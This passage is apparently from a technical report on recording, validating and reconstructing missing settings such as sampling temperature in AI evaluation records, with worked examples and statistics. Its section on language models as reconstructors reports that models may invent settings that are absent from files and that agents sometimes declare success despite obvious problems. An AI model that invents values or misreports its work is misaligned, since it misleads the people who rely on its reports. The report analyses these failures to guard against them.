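HL7's code `masked` can itself reveal too much, because the recipient learns that something is being hidden. HL7 members voted 14–0 to back guidance to use `unknown` in such cases instead. That may be right for a diagnosis, but it makes the entry untrue. An evaluator who keeps a temperature setting secret reveals almost nothing by saying so, and should mark it as withheld.

The other dispute, in HL7's *Providers should not be required to provide the precise reason*, was over how precise the reason for a missing value has to be. The answer was that a system should give the reason if it can identify it. Evaluation records need the same flexibility, including a general code for gaps that nobody can explain, so that people don't have to invent a reason.

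The public DNA sequence databases added compulsory fields to archives that already contained years of records. Their joint body, INSDC, made the country and date of collection compulsory for new samples by the end of May 2023, unless the submitter declares a valid exemption. It scheduled the same rule for all new sequence records by the end of 2024. The date needs to be accurate only to the year. An evaluator could likewise record a temperature as "between 0 and 0.5" if a surviving note gives only that range.

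INSDC's *missing value reporting* lists the terms for exemptions, such as `not collected`, `not provided` and `restricted access`, along with eight more specific reasons, one of which covers data agreements from before 2023. Submitters may use the terms only in compulsory fields, and they leave out optional fields that have no value. BioSamples' *Value Reporting Recommendations* explains that a `not collected` value will always be missing, while a `not provided` value may arrive later, so only the second is worth following up. BioSamples removes any other filler that submitters enter.

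DataCite, which registers identifiers for research data, has ten codes for compulsory fields without a value. DataCite's *Standard values for unknown information* separates `:unav`, a value that is unavailable and possibly unknown, from `:unkn`, a value known to be unknown. The terms "unreported" and "unknown" in Every Eval Ever leave this distinction unclear. Software can easily recognise the codes, but because they replace the value, they can end up where a real value is expected. DataCite warns about the effect on citations with an example that begins ":unkn 9999: :none. :null." The number 9999 stands in place of the year, and a program that averaged publication years would include it.

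FITS and DICOM can mark a blank but don't give the reason for it. The closest codes in the other three systems to the six blank temperatures are:

| Blank temperature | FHIR | Sequence databases | DataCite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never recorded | `not-asked` | `not collected` | `:unkn` |
| Recorded but lost | `unknown` | no match | `:unkn` |
| Left unset, undisclosed default | no match | no match | no match |
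| Not applicable | `not-applicable` | `not applicable` | `:unap` |
| Withheld | `masked` | `restricted access` | `:unal` |
| Not yet looked up | `temp-unknown` | `not provided` | `:unav` |

None of the three has a code for an undisclosed default, probably because a patient's date of birth has no default value. Evaluation records need a new code for this case, which is likely to be one of the most common.

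### A format for one setting

A usable entry for a setting has six parts:

- `value`: the setting, or `null` if there is none
- `state`: recorded, reconstructed or unknown
- `reason`: a missing-value code if the value is `null`
- `source`: the file, document or person that supports the entry
- `entered_by`: the person or program that made the entry
- `entered_at`: the time of the entry

Keeping the reason separate from the value, as FHIR does for dates, means that the value is always a number or `null`. The six invented runs below have the six kinds of blank, in the same order as before:

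```yaml
run_a:
  temperature_requested: {value: null, state: unknown, reason: not_recorded,
    source: "run.py at commit 4be19d0 saves no sampling settings",
    entered_by: r.osei, entered_at: 2026-11-20T10:14Z}
run_b:
  temperature_requested: {value: null, state: unknown, reason: lost,
    source: "backup index lists config.json; disk failed in August",
    entered_by: r.osei, entered_at: 2026-11-20T10:31Z}
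run_c:
  temperature_requested: {value: null, state: recorded, reason: not_set,
    source: "saved request 0001 has no temperature field",
    entered_by: evalkit 2.8.1, entered_at: 2026-11-18T09:02Z}
  temperature_effective: {value: null, state: unknown,
    reason: undisclosed_default,
    source: "provider's API reference, read 2026-11-18",
    entered_by: r.osei, entered_at: 2026-11-18T11:40Z}
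run_d:
  temperature_requested: {value: null, state: recorded, reason: not_applicable,
    source: "saved error response: parameter not supported",
    entered_by: evalkit 2.8.1, entered_at: 2026-11-19T14:05Z}
  temperature_effective: {value: null, state: unknown,
    reason: undisclosed_default,
    source: "provider's API reference, read 2026-11-19",
    entered_by: r.osei, entered_at: 2026-11-19T15:20Z}
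run_e:
  temperature_requested: {value: null, state: recorded, reason: withheld,
    source: "private header held by Examplelab",
    entered_by: m.lind, entered_at: 2026-11-21T08:50Z}
run_f:
  temperature_requested: {value: null, state: unknown, reason: not_checked,
    source: "results table with no temperature column",
    entered_by: importer 1.2, entered_at: 2026-11-22T16:00Z}
```

The requested temperature is unknown only for runs A, B and F. For runs C and D, the harness recorded during the run that it had sent no temperature or couldn't send one, so only the effective temperature is unknown. Run E has a recorded value that isn't public.

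The `source` part helps the next person decide whether to look for a missing value. Run A's entry shows that searching for a settings file would be a waste of time, while run B's names the file to look for if someone recovers the disk. Run F's entry comes from a program and doesn't imply that anyone has looked.

Writing six parts for each of 30 settings would be tedious. The harness can use a single line, such as `temperature: 0.7` or `temperature: not_set`, for each setting it records itself during the run. It can keep the six-part form for other gaps and for anything people add later.

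### Validation rules

A format with a code for every kind of gap still won't stop someone from typing 0. A validator, a program that checks each header before an archive accepts it, can enforce rules that make this harder:

1. An entry has either a value or a reason. It can't have both, and it can't have neither.
2. The value of a numeric setting is a number within the permitted range or `null`. The validator rejects −1, 9999, "N/A" and empty strings.
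3. No program fills in a default when it reads or imports a header. In Python, `config.get("temperature", 0)` returns 0 if the configuration has no temperature, and the result looks exactly like a real 0. An importer should write `not_checked` instead.
4. A value marked as recorded needs a source file from the run itself, such as a saved request, and the validator checks that the file contains the same value.
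5. A default taken from a provider's documentation can go only in the effective field, and its state is reconstructed. The requested temperature remains `not_set`.
6. Nobody overwrites an entry. If someone finds the lost file, they add a new entry with their name and the date, and the old one stays. Every Eval Ever has a similar policy for whole records, which contributors can correct or retract but not change.

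The invented archive near the start of this report had 20 runs with no recorded temperature, and a colleague filled in 0 for all of them. Under these rules, the validator would reject those entries if they were marked as recorded, because no file from the runs contains a temperature of 0. The colleague could still mark them as reconstructed and cite "usual practice" as the source. The validator can't check whether that is good evidence, but an analyst would see the label and could leave the 20 runs out. Twenty identical values that one person entered within a minute would also be a warning sign.

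### Compulsory or optional fields

The main disagreement over record formats is whether to make fields compulsory. Contributors are unlikely to leave out a compulsory field by accident, because the archive rejects a header without it. But a contributor who doesn't know the value then has to abandon the submission or invent a value.

Required fields can also keep out useful data. If Every Eval Ever had required a named platform, about 99% of its current runs would be missing or contain a guess. Excluding those runs would have been expensive, since Batzner and colleagues estimate that reproducing the collection with a mid-priced model would cost about $221,000.

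Making a field optional removes the pressure to invent values, but it also lets people skip values they know. A contributor who knows the temperature but doesn't enter it produces the same record as one who doesn't know it. Few runs in Every Eval Ever have a platform recorded, which shows that an optional field can go mostly unfilled. This is weaker evidence that people skipped the field because it was optional, since so many of the results come from published papers whose authors never filled in the form.

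The middle course is to make the field compulsory but let contributors who don't know the value enter "unknown" with a reason. DICOM's Type 2 fields work much like this, but without the reason. In FHIR and the sequence databases, contributors are asked for a reason.

If marking a setting "unknown" takes one click and finding its value takes five minutes, people in a hurry will choose "unknown". Requiring them to record where they looked helps, because writing that down takes almost as long as checking the obvious place. It helps more if the harness fills in every value it has access to, so that people have to do extra work only when they report a gap. An archive could also publish each contributor's share of unknown values, but setting a target for that share would tempt people to guess again.

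The middle course is the best choice for the tier 1 settings in an evaluation header and for temperature, which people often fill in from habit. The remaining settings can stay optional, since requiring a reason for each of 30 gaps would encourage people to paste the same reason into all of them.

An archive that adopts this rule also has to decide what to do with its old records. FITS doesn't allow a new version to invalidate an existing file, and the sequence databases have their term for agreements from before 2023. An evaluation archive can have a program enter `not_checked` wherever an old record lacks a newly compulsory field. The program shouldn't enter `not_recorded`, because that would mean someone had established that no record was made.

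### Two honest records

In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) tested whether four models point out that correlation alone does not establish causation. They nearly always did so when asked for academic analysis, but rarely when asked for management advice. Okumura left each model at its default temperature to match ordinary use, and because temperature 0 would have undermined the purpose of repeating each prompt ten times. Okumura warns that these defaults may be undisclosed, differ between models and change without notice.

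In the format above, the requested temperature would be `not_set` and the effective one `undisclosed_default`. These values let a reader judge which comparisons are at risk. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave an adequate warning in 100% of academic responses and 16.7% of advisory ones. Temperature is an unlikely cause of the drop because the model presumably had the same default in both conditions. Small differences between models are harder to interpret because the models may have run at different temperatures. Okumura recommends follow-up studies with a fixed temperature, although Claude Opus 4.7, one of the four models, accepts only its default.

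The other example comes from a project that repeats a study in which a language model estimates people's answers to a depression questionnaire from interview transcripts. Its log, *Complete Run History & Statistical Analysis*, compares prompts that include retrieved examples with prompts that don't. In January 2026 the developers fixed a bug in the function that extracts evidence from the model's output. Before the fix, the function returned an empty result instead of an error when the output was malformed. There was then no evidence to use in searching for examples, so a run labelled as using examples could have gone ahead without them.

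The log lists runs 1 to 9 as "Unknown" for a bug that left no trace and occurred only when the model produced malformed output. It lists run 10 as affected and runs after the fix as unaffected. The developers didn't accept plausible early results as proof that the bug had never occurred. A second bug always added an unwanted message to the prompt when the search found no examples. The log lists runs 1 to 12 as affected by this bug because there was no doubt about it.

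"Unknown" here means that it is unclear whether a bug affected the run, so an analyst can't be sure of the effective prompt. According to the log, the only way to find out was to repeat the nine runs. If the project had saved every raw response, the developers could have searched the files for malformed output instead.

For run 7, the same log gives the code commit as "Current dev branch". The field looks filled in, but a branch moves with each new commit, so a later reader can't tell which code ran. A validator that accepted only a commit hash or a missing-value code in that field would have rejected the entry while the developers could still look up the commit.

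## Reconstructing settings after the run

Other evidence can sometimes establish a setting that is missing from the header. The table below ranks that evidence roughly from strongest to weakest. The order is based on judgement, not on measured error rates.

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Response metadata and billing records | The model the server named, the date, token counts, reasons for stopping | A bill can combine several runs, and a server can misname the model |
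| Saved requests | The exact settings the evaluator sent | The server may have ignored them, or the file may come from a trial run |
| The code at the run's commit | What the program would normally have sent | Someone may have overridden it on the command line or edited the file without committing |
| The library's default at the installed version | The value if the code left the setting out | A reader may look up today's default, or the default may belong to the provider and not the library |
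| The authors' memory | Reasons and choices that nobody wrote down | People may remember the plan, or a later run |
| Common practice | Values worth testing | Programs for the same benchmark have different defaults |

The best source also depends on the setting. The response is better evidence of which model answered than the request is, but the request is usually better evidence of the temperature, because responses rarely repeat it.

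Billing records can help show whether a model reasoned before answering. Suppose a log contains 200 answers of about 400 tokens each, or 80,000 tokens in total, but the provider billed 1.2 million output tokens that day. The model most likely reasoned before it answered, but a colleague may have used the same API key for another run. The evaluator should check for other runs before recording anything about reasoning effort.

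Outsiders seldom have response metadata. *ODD+LLM* (2026) checked whether 28 published simulations with language model agents contained enough information to reconstruct them, and none reported a fingerprint of the serving system. Anyone repairing a record of someone else's run should therefore first ask the authors for their raw responses.

### Reading old code and old defaults

People can easily record the wrong default by looking it up in the current version of a library instead of the version the run used. For example, a script from 2024 might call a library without setting a temperature when the library's default was 1.0. If a later release changed the default to 0.7, someone who checks today's documentation will record 0.7 instead of 1.0 and cite the official manual.

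To avoid this, the evaluator has to find the installed version first. A lock file (a list of exact package versions), a container image or a package list in the log will usually show it. If the project only requires "version 1.4 or later", the date of the run at least rules out versions released after it.

An old default can affect where a model runs as well as how it samples. When Batzner and colleagues reran public HELM evaluations, they found that HELM 0.3.0 had sent requests for Pythia-6.9B to the hosting company Together.ai if the configuration didn't name a host. Their own run used Hugging Face's software on a local machine. The published settings didn't mention Together.ai, so they had to identify the original host from HELM's old files and code.

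HELM's *Reproducing Leaderboards* tells users to start from the configuration files for the leaderboard version they want to repeat. This is the right approach for benchmark settings, but those files don't pin the versions of the other packages on the machine.

Authors' memories are most useful when they lead to a file. Asking "Which temperature did you use, and where could we check?" is better than asking "Was the temperature 0?", because a busy person may just agree with the second. If no written record is found, the header can cite the conversation and its date as the source, and the value counts as reconstructed.

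Common practice should only suggest which values to test. For GPQA Diamond alone, public programs have three different default temperatures.

### Rebuilding a setup from the paper alone

For many published evaluations, readers have only the paper. Pattnayak and Bhatia, who proposed the ten-field card, tried to rebuild the evaluation setup for 20 of the papers they had audited, working from each paper and its appendix without code or other online material. They report success for 2 of the 20.

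Their criterion was strict. A reconstruction counted only if the paper fully specified the model configuration, prompts, decoding parameters (the sampling settings), retrieval state and evaluation protocol. But their own breakdown of the 20 papers contradicts the two successes. The last column below converts their percentages into numbers of papers:

| Item | Fully specified | Partly specified | Missing | Papers in which it blocked reconstruction |
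|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Decoding parameters | 0 | 14 | 6 | 12 |
| Generation prompt | 0 | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| Evaluation protocol | 4 | 16 | 0 | 4 |
| Retrieval snapshot | 4 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Tools and APIs | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Randomness controls | 4 | 6 | 10 | 16 |

No paper fully specified its base model, decoding parameters or generation prompt, so the number of successes should be zero under the stated criterion.

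The last column suggests an explanation. The base model was an obstacle for only two papers and was missing from exactly two, so an incomplete description of it apparently didn't count as an obstacle. The two successes are probably papers whose gaps seemed small enough to work around. The result is best reported as 0 of 20 under the strict criterion and 2 of 20 under a more lenient one that the paper doesn't define.

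The correction matters mostly to anyone quoting the 10%, since either result supports the general conclusion that the text of a paper is rarely enough to rebuild a setup. With only 20 papers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32% for two successes and from 0% to 17% for none. Neither result shows how many of the setups someone could have rebuilt with the authors' code.

The most common obstacle was missing randomness controls, such as a seed or a policy on repeated runs. A missing seed, though, matters only for repeating a run exactly.

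### Converters that fill gaps silently

Software also reconstructs settings, often without labelling them. Every Eval Ever has converters that translate logs from HELM, Inspect and EleutherAI's harness into its common format. Several of their fallbacks fit poorly with its policy of leaving out unknown parameters:

| Missing from the original log | What the converter does | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
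| A known deployment for a HELM model | Uses other model fields and makes a "best-effort" inference about the platform | A guess about the provider looks like a record of it |
| Request times in a HELM log | Uses the time of retrieval as the time of the evaluation | An old run appears to be recent |
| A numeric score for one answer in an EleutherAI log | Stores a score of 0.0 and marks the answer incorrect | A gap in the data looks like a failure by the model |

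The replaced date could be particularly misleading for a run that used an alias. If someone converts a 2024 log in 2026, a reader trying to work out which version the alias pointed to will look at the wrong year. The fallback is also unnecessary, because the converter could leave the evaluation time out.

The zero scores affect any analysis of individual answers. Suppose a log has 500 answers, of which 400 are correct, 80 are wrong and 20 have no score. The model was right on 83.3% of the scored answers. After conversion, the 20 unscored answers count as wrong and the model's accuracy falls to 80%.

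Both problems can leave traces. An evaluation time identical to the retrieval time suggests that the converter had no real evaluation time to record. Zero scores are harder to spot, but the converter takes the overall score from a different part of EleutherAI's output, so the overall score may no longer match the average of the individual scores.

Other inferences in the converters are much safer. If a HELM log has no mean score, the converter divides the sum by the count, which gives the same number. For Inspect logs, the converter can replace `gpt-4o-mini` with `gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18`, using the model name in the responses. This reconstruction is based on strong evidence, and the record would be better still if it included that evidence.

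These descriptions apply to the converters at version 0.2.2 of the format, and the code may have changed since. Anyone who relies on a converted field should check which version of the code produced the record. Existing records can't be changed, so after a fix to the code, someone would have to convert the original logs again and submit new records.

A converter can avoid all this by storing a label with each inferred value, such as `platform_source: inferred from model name`.

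### What a rerun can and can't identify

If the documents don't settle a question, the evaluator can rerun the benchmark and compare the results. Batzner and colleagues did this for three models (Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B v1.3 and Falcon-7B) on 14 HELM benchmarks, which gave 42 combinations. They matched official and local items by a hash of the full prompt and the first correct answer. They then counted how often the two scores for an item were the same, so two different wrong answers count as agreement.

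They could match the items in 39 of the 42 combinations. The other three paired each model with the product-matching benchmark, for which the official and local runs had drawn entirely different examples. To test whether package versions were responsible, they ran HELM in two software environments. The environment with pandas 2.0.3 reproduced the official examples, and the one with pandas 2.3.3 reproduced the local ones. The environments also had different versions of NumPy, another data library, so the evidence that pandas was responsible comes from HELM's code, which builds the list of product pairs with a pandas function and then samples from it by position.

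On a reasoning benchmark called SyntheticReasoning-Natural, Pythia's official answers were all empty and scored 0, while some of the local answers earned points. The settings (temperature 0, up to 20 tokens and a stop at the first line break) did not reveal the reason. HELM's lower-level files showed that Pythia had produced text through Together.ai, but every answer began with a line break, so HELM removed all the text before scoring.

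The third notable result was on WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, where official and local scores agreed 92.2%, 92.0% and 92.7% of the time for the three models. WikiFact uses a temperature of 1, so some disagreement is normal. If a model has probability *p* of scoring a point on an item in any one run, two runs get the same score with probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

The first term is the probability that both runs succeed, and the second is the probability that both fail. At *p* = 0.04 on every item, the formula gives 92.3%, so sampling alone could produce the observed agreement. If *p* varies between items, average agreement rises by twice the variance of *p*, because two runs nearly always agree on very easy and very hard items.

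This makes sampling a plausible explanation for WikiFact, but it doesn't rule out others. The recipe asked for five answers per item, but the official files contain only one and the local files contain all five, so the two runs weren't quite the same test. The 8% disagreement could also include the effect of a small change in the serving software.

Some smaller differences remained on other benchmarks, mostly for Pythia. They could come from the checkpoint, the numerical precision, the tokenizer or the low-level code, but there isn't enough evidence to tell these causes apart.

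In all these cases, the rerun exposed a mismatch but didn't identify its cause. When Batzner and colleagues could prove a cause, they did so by reading old code and files or by changing the software environment. If a rerun scores 4 points lower, the evaluator should therefore record the difference as a fact and any explanation as a hypothesis until separate evidence supports it.

### A worked example with repeated answers

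Repeated answers can sometimes help to estimate a lost temperature. In this invented example, an old log contains 200 questions that the evaluator asked twice, and the two answers are identical for 188 of them (94%). A colleague repeats the procedure at three temperatures and finds identical answers 98% of the time at temperature 0, 93% at 0.7 and 88% at 1.

If the pairs are independent and each matches with probability *r*, the probability of exactly 188 matches is

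P(188 | *r*) = C(200, 188) × *r*¹⁸⁸ × (1 − *r*)¹²

where C(200, 188) is the number of ways to choose which 188 pairs match.

| Temperature | Matching rate | Expected matches | Probability of exactly 188 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 196 | 0.056% |
| 0.7 | 93% | 186 | 10.0% |
| 1 | 88% | 176 | 0.20% |

The log is therefore about 180 times as probable at temperature 0.7 as at 0, and about 50 times as probable at 0.7 as at 1. These figures are called likelihood ratios. The evidence against temperature 0 comes from the 12 mismatches. Each is 3.5 times as likely at 0.7 as at 0 (7% against 2%), so together they favour 0.7 by a factor of about 3.4 million. The 188 matches each slightly favour temperature 0, and together they reduce the ratio to about 180.

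The probability that the temperature was 0.7 depends on both the likelihood ratio and how plausible each value was beforehand. If all three values were equally plausible, the probability is about 98%. If the evaluator used temperature 0 for 90% of similar runs and each of the other two values for 5%, it is about 89%.

Even 98% would be misleading, because the calculation assumes that one of the three temperatures is right. Suppose the colleague later tries a temperature of 0.5 and finds a matching rate of 95%. The probability of 188 matches at that rate is 9.7%, almost the same as at 0.7, so the colleague can't tell from the log which of the two temperatures was used. Any setting with a matching rate between about 91% and 96% would fit reasonably well.

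The model may also have changed since the original run. If the old version gave matching answers only 94% of the time at temperature 0, the log would look as it does. A different top-p, reasoning effort or server load could have a similar effect. The matching rates from the reruns are also estimates. If the colleague measured each rate on 200 pairs, the 93% figure has a standard error of 1.8 points.

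The correct entry is therefore "0.7, reconstructed", with the three tested temperatures and the dates of the reruns. This entry belongs in the field for the effective temperature, because the answers depend on the setting the server applied. The requested temperature is still unknown. Testing more values would narrow the estimate, and an exact snapshot would remove most of the doubt about the model, but the temperature would still be an estimate because it was not recorded during the run.

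### Choosing the setting that matches the published score

If a paper gives only a total score, you can sometimes infer a setting by trying several and keeping the one that reproduces the score. Biderman and colleagues reconstructed Mixtral's prompt style in much this way. It worked because the two styles they compared produced scores about 25 points apart, so the match was unlikely to be due to chance.

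Inferring settings by matching the published score works badly when the candidate settings score about the same. Suppose an evaluator runs 12 combinations of prompt, temperature and token limit once each, and all of them would average the published score over many runs. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, each combination has about a 20% chance of landing within half a point of the published score. At least one of the 12 will do so about 93% of the time, and chance determines which.

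The reasoning is circular if an evaluator infers a setting by matching the published score and then uses the match to support that score. For example, if a paper reports 71% and a team chooses temperature 0.7 because its run at that temperature also gave 71%, the team can't cite the run as confirmation that the published result is reproducible. It would have chosen another temperature if the scores had differed.

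Reconstructing settings by matching a published score is even less reliable when the score is wrong, because the search will favour settings that reproduce the error. Someone trying to reproduce Pythia's official zero on SyntheticReasoning-Natural could have tried a limit of one token, which would probably also have scored close to zero. The header would then list a false token limit and omit the real cause, which involved line breaks.

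An evaluator can choose the setting using one part of the evidence and test it on another. If the paper reports several benchmarks from the same configuration, the evaluator can pick the setting that fits the first two and write down the scores they expect on the rest before running them. Matching individual answers is a stronger test than matching a total score, because many settings can produce a total of 71%, but far fewer will reproduce the particular wrong answers in an old log.

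### Language models as reconstructors

Searching old code, logs and papers for a setting is tedious, so many people will give the job to a language model. Current models are good at finding things in long documents, but a model asked for a temperature may supply one even if the files don't contain it.

*Enriching Experiment Artifacts with LLMs for Comprehensive and Understandable Documentation* (Warmuth, Hauser and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that uses an LLM to write descriptions of scripts and result files from computer network experiments. As safeguards, the prompt forbids the LLM to speculate or invent parameters, and the system keeps any existing description by default.

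Their evaluation doesn't show whether the first safeguard works. They tested six open models on three experiments and measured how similar the generated descriptions were to ones the researchers had written. Every model's average similarity was between 0.27 and 0.30, on a scale where unrelated sentences would score about 0. Similarity is a poor test for invented details, because a description with the wrong temperature would probably score almost as well as one with the right one.

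The system's prompts also tell the model to avoid timestamps, hashes and most parameter values, which make a catalogue entry hard to read but which a run header needs. Warmuth and colleagues say that generated descriptions should carry a clear label, but leave this to future work. An archive that adopts such a system should label generated descriptions from the start, because it may be impossible to tell later which descriptions a person wrote.

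Models may also overestimate how much a paper specifies. In *ARA*, Riehl, Marin and colleagues (2026) had a model read 213 computational science articles and rate how fully someone could rebuild the work from the text. On a four-level scale, its ratings averaged about one level higher than assessments based on people's attempts to replicate the work. The gap was largest, at 1.3 levels, for experiments, the category that includes configurations and runtime conditions.

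Part of this gap may exist because people who replicate a study have more information than the text gives. They run into problems that aren't visible in it, and some contact the authors or look at the code. But a model asked "Is this setup fully specified?" is limited to the text in the same way, so an evaluator shouldn't treat "yes" as evidence that it is.

Studies of agents that try to reproduce whole papers suggest what goes wrong:

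- In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (2026), a system that received the paper and its files, but couldn't run anything, usually understood the claim. It still often failed to recover the parameters needed to run the work.
- Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, describe four attempts to have agents write a research paper from start to finish. The recurring failures included a bias towards defaults from the training data and declaring success despite obvious problems.
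- *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (2026) had agents reproduce 13 astronomy papers from *Nature*. Eleven had at least one ambiguity that left more than one way to carry out the work.

The bias towards defaults matters most when a setting has been lost. If a model enters temperature 0 because most of the scripts in its training data use 0, it is relying on common practice, the weakest evidence in the ranking, but the answer may still look like the result of a careful search through the files.

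The astronomy study found that auditing can stop an AI system from filling in missing information without good grounds just to get an answer, although it can't replace experience in the field. None of these studies measured how often a model invents a setting, so the rate is unknown. It probably varies a lot between models, and results from the small open models that Warmuth and colleagues tested are weak evidence about the strongest current ones.

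An evaluator can measure how often a model invents a missing setting by taking 50 complete run headers, removing the temperature from each header and from every file that contains or implies it, and asking the model to find the temperature. The correct response is "unknown" in all 50 cases, so any number the model gives is invented. The evaluator should also include some cases where the temperature is still in one of the files, because a model that always answered "unknown" would otherwise pass despite being useless.

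When a model is used to reconstruct missing settings, it should return a file name, a line number and an exact quotation for each setting, or "unknown" if it finds none. A short program can then check that the quotation is in the file, but a person still has to check that it is relevant. For example, the line `temperature = 0.7` may be in the file but belong to the grader, to disabled code or to a different experiment.

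These checks are still needed even if the rebuilt evaluation runs. *Beyond Execution* (2026) argues that code can run successfully without faithfully reproducing the original work, especially if an agent has had to work around missing software or a tight computing budget. Its system writes down the claims, datasets, baselines and metrics of the paper being reproduced before it starts coding. Similarly, listing what the evidence supports about a lost setting before rebuilding the evaluation makes it easy to spot a default that the agent adds later to make the program run.

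### Amending the record

The rule against overwriting entries also applies to reconstructed settings. The evaluator appends the new value with its evidence and leaves the original header unchanged, because other people may have used that header in an analysis and need to see what it contained at the time.

Every Eval Ever's proposed rules apply this principle to whole records. For a minor error, such as a typo in a model name, the contributor submits a corrected record. The old record gets a `superseded_by` field pointing to the new one, which gets a `preceded_by` field pointing back. If a record should never have been submitted or came from faulty data, the maintainers mark it as retracted and give a brief reason, but don't delete it. Batzner and colleagues hadn't yet had a dispute over contributed data when they wrote these rules, so we don't yet know how well they work.

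They also describe a hypothetical case in which nobody has made a clear error. An agent's developers complain that a public leaderboard tested it with an outdated harness, while someone else argues that the result is still a valid record of what the leaderboard published. The maintainers would keep the record, mark it as disputed, link to the discussion and invite the developers to submit a new run. This is a good model for disagreements over a reconstructed setting, since two people can reasonably infer different temperatures from the same old log.

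For a single setting, replacing the whole record is more than the evaluator needs. A list of amendments at the end of the header is enough. The one below continues the invented example of the 200 repeated questions and uses the same labels for each value's state as before:

```yaml
temperature_requested: {value: null, state: unknown, reason: not_recorded}
temperature_effective: {value: null, state: unknown, reason: not_recorded}
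amendments:
  - id: 1
    field: temperature_effective
    value: 0.7
    state: reconstructed
    source: "agreement.csv: 188 of 200 match; reruns at 0, 0.7 and 1 only"
    entered_by: r.osei
    entered_at: 2026-11-24T15:30Z
  - id: 2
    retracts: 1
    reason: "saved request found; 0.5 was not among the reruns"
    entered_by: m.lind
    entered_at: 2026-12-02T09:12Z
  - id: 3
    field: temperature_requested
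    value: 0.5
    state: recorded
    source: "request_0001.json, saved during the original run"
    entered_by: m.lind
    entered_at: 2026-12-02T09:15Z
```

In November, R. Osei entered an estimated temperature of 0.7. A week later, M. Lind found a saved request with a temperature of 0.5, retracted the estimate and entered 0.5 as the requested value. That value counts as recorded, even though Lind entered it much later, because the harness saved it during the run.

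The effective temperature is unknown again. It was probably 0.5, but the request doesn't prove that the server applied that value. If reruns at 0.5 give a matching rate near 94%, Lind can add a fourth amendment that lists the effective temperature as 0.5, marked as reconstructed, and cites the request and the reruns.

Anyone who used the header between 24 November and 2 December can see from the dates that their analysis relied on the retracted value, but only if they look at the header again. An archive should therefore let users subscribe to changes or publish a list of recent amendments. Analysts can help by saving each header's hash and the date they downloaded it.

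## Drawing conclusions when some settings are unknown

If nobody can reconstruct a setting, the analyst has to decide what the result still supports, starting with whether it would support the claim even if the record were complete. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 of them, the gap was too small to show that the higher-ranked model was better, and finding a missing temperature setting would not have changed that.

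For the results that pass this check, there are six options:

| Option | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the evaluation | Produces a result with known settings | Costs money, and the model may no longer be available |
| Bound the effect | Needs no guess about the actual setting | The range may be too wide to be useful |
| Test sensitivity on a similar model | Still possible after the original model has gone | The original may react differently |
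| Analyse the result as a separate group | Keeps the result without inventing a value | The group may mix very different settings |
| Exclude the result | Leaves only results with known settings | Loses data and can bias what remains |
| Narrow the claim | Costs nothing and is always possible | May give up the conclusion readers care about |

### Reruns, bounds and sensitivity tests

Rerunning the evaluation is usually best if the same model snapshot is available and the evaluation costs little to run. In a comparison of two models, only the one with the missing setting needs to be rerun, as long as the benchmark, harness and provider are still the same.

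Simple arithmetic can sometimes bound an unknown value. *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026) gives an example of a language service that returns probabilities of 0.55 and 0.25 for two of four possible meanings. The other two share the remaining 0.20, so each has a probability between 0 and 0.20, and entering 0 for both would be wrong. The same reasoning gives the 3.2-point limit on the effect of leaving out 16 of 500 tasks.

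Arithmetic can't put a limit on the effect of an unknown temperature in this way, but the analyst can calculate how large the effect would have to be to overturn the conclusion. Yang and Chen do this for a different unknown, the number of private model versions that a developer tested before submitting the best one to a leaderboard. Picking the best of many versions inflates the score, partly because the winner is likely to have been lucky. Outsiders rarely know how many versions were tested, although Meta is known to have tested 27 before one Llama 4 release.

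Yang and Chen therefore calculate how many hidden versions a developer could have tested before its lead would no longer hold up. The answer depends on how strongly the versions' scores are correlated, since near-identical versions offer few extra chances of a lucky score. In one illustration, a lead holds up against as many as 17 versions if every pair has a correlation of at least 0.56, but not against 27. Readers can then judge the claim by their own estimate of how many versions the developer tested, accepting it at five, for example, and rejecting it at 27, without having to trust the analyst's guess.

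If the original model is no longer available, testing a similar one can give a rough idea of a setting's effect. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, for example, ran ten model configurations at a temperature of 0.1 and checked whether 0 would have made a difference. The study gave 192 case descriptions to eight of the configurations at both temperatures, and the diagnoses agreed in 97.5% of the 1,536 comparisons. It couldn't test the other two, both Claude models, because the provider had retired them.

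The eight results make a large effect on the Claude models less likely, but they don't measure it. They also cover only a tiny change in temperature. If the unknown value could be anything from 0 to 1, the test has to cover that whole range.

The most similar model may not let you change the setting you need to test. *Characterizing LLM scientific concept generation* ran GPT-4.1 at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3, but ran GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 only at their defaults because they had no temperature setting. Someone with an old GPT-4.1 result couldn't use either newer model to test the effect of temperature. When several similar models are available, it is safer to base the bound on the one whose results change most than on the average.

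### Separate groups, exclusions and narrower claims

Results with an unknown temperature can be given their own row in a table without harm, but treating "unknown" as one more temperature in a statistical model is riskier. Medical statisticians call this the missing-indicator method, and *A comparison of different methods to handle missing data* advises against relying on it alone.

*Imputation of missing covariate in randomized controlled trials with a continuous outcome* explains one source of the problem. The method averages a comparison that adjusts for the missing factor with one that can't. Suppose two laboratories' models are equally good, but the second laboratory's runs score 4 points higher because of their temperature, which is recorded for only half of the runs. Adjustment correctly reduces the difference to 0 in that half, but the difference stays at 4 in the other half, so the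 combined estimate is about 2 points.

The method can still reduce bias when a value's absence is strong evidence of what the value was. For example, if nearly everyone who failed to record a temperature had used the provider's default, "unknown" would be a fairly good label for "default".

Excluding incomplete results is reasonable when there are few of them and they look like the rest. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, dropped 181 of 4,576 leaderboard models because some of their results were missing. Kearns had first checked whether the gaps were related to the models' size, publication date or overall performance, and found no relationship. This check takes a few minutes and is worth reporting, although it can't rule out a relationship with something nobody recorded.

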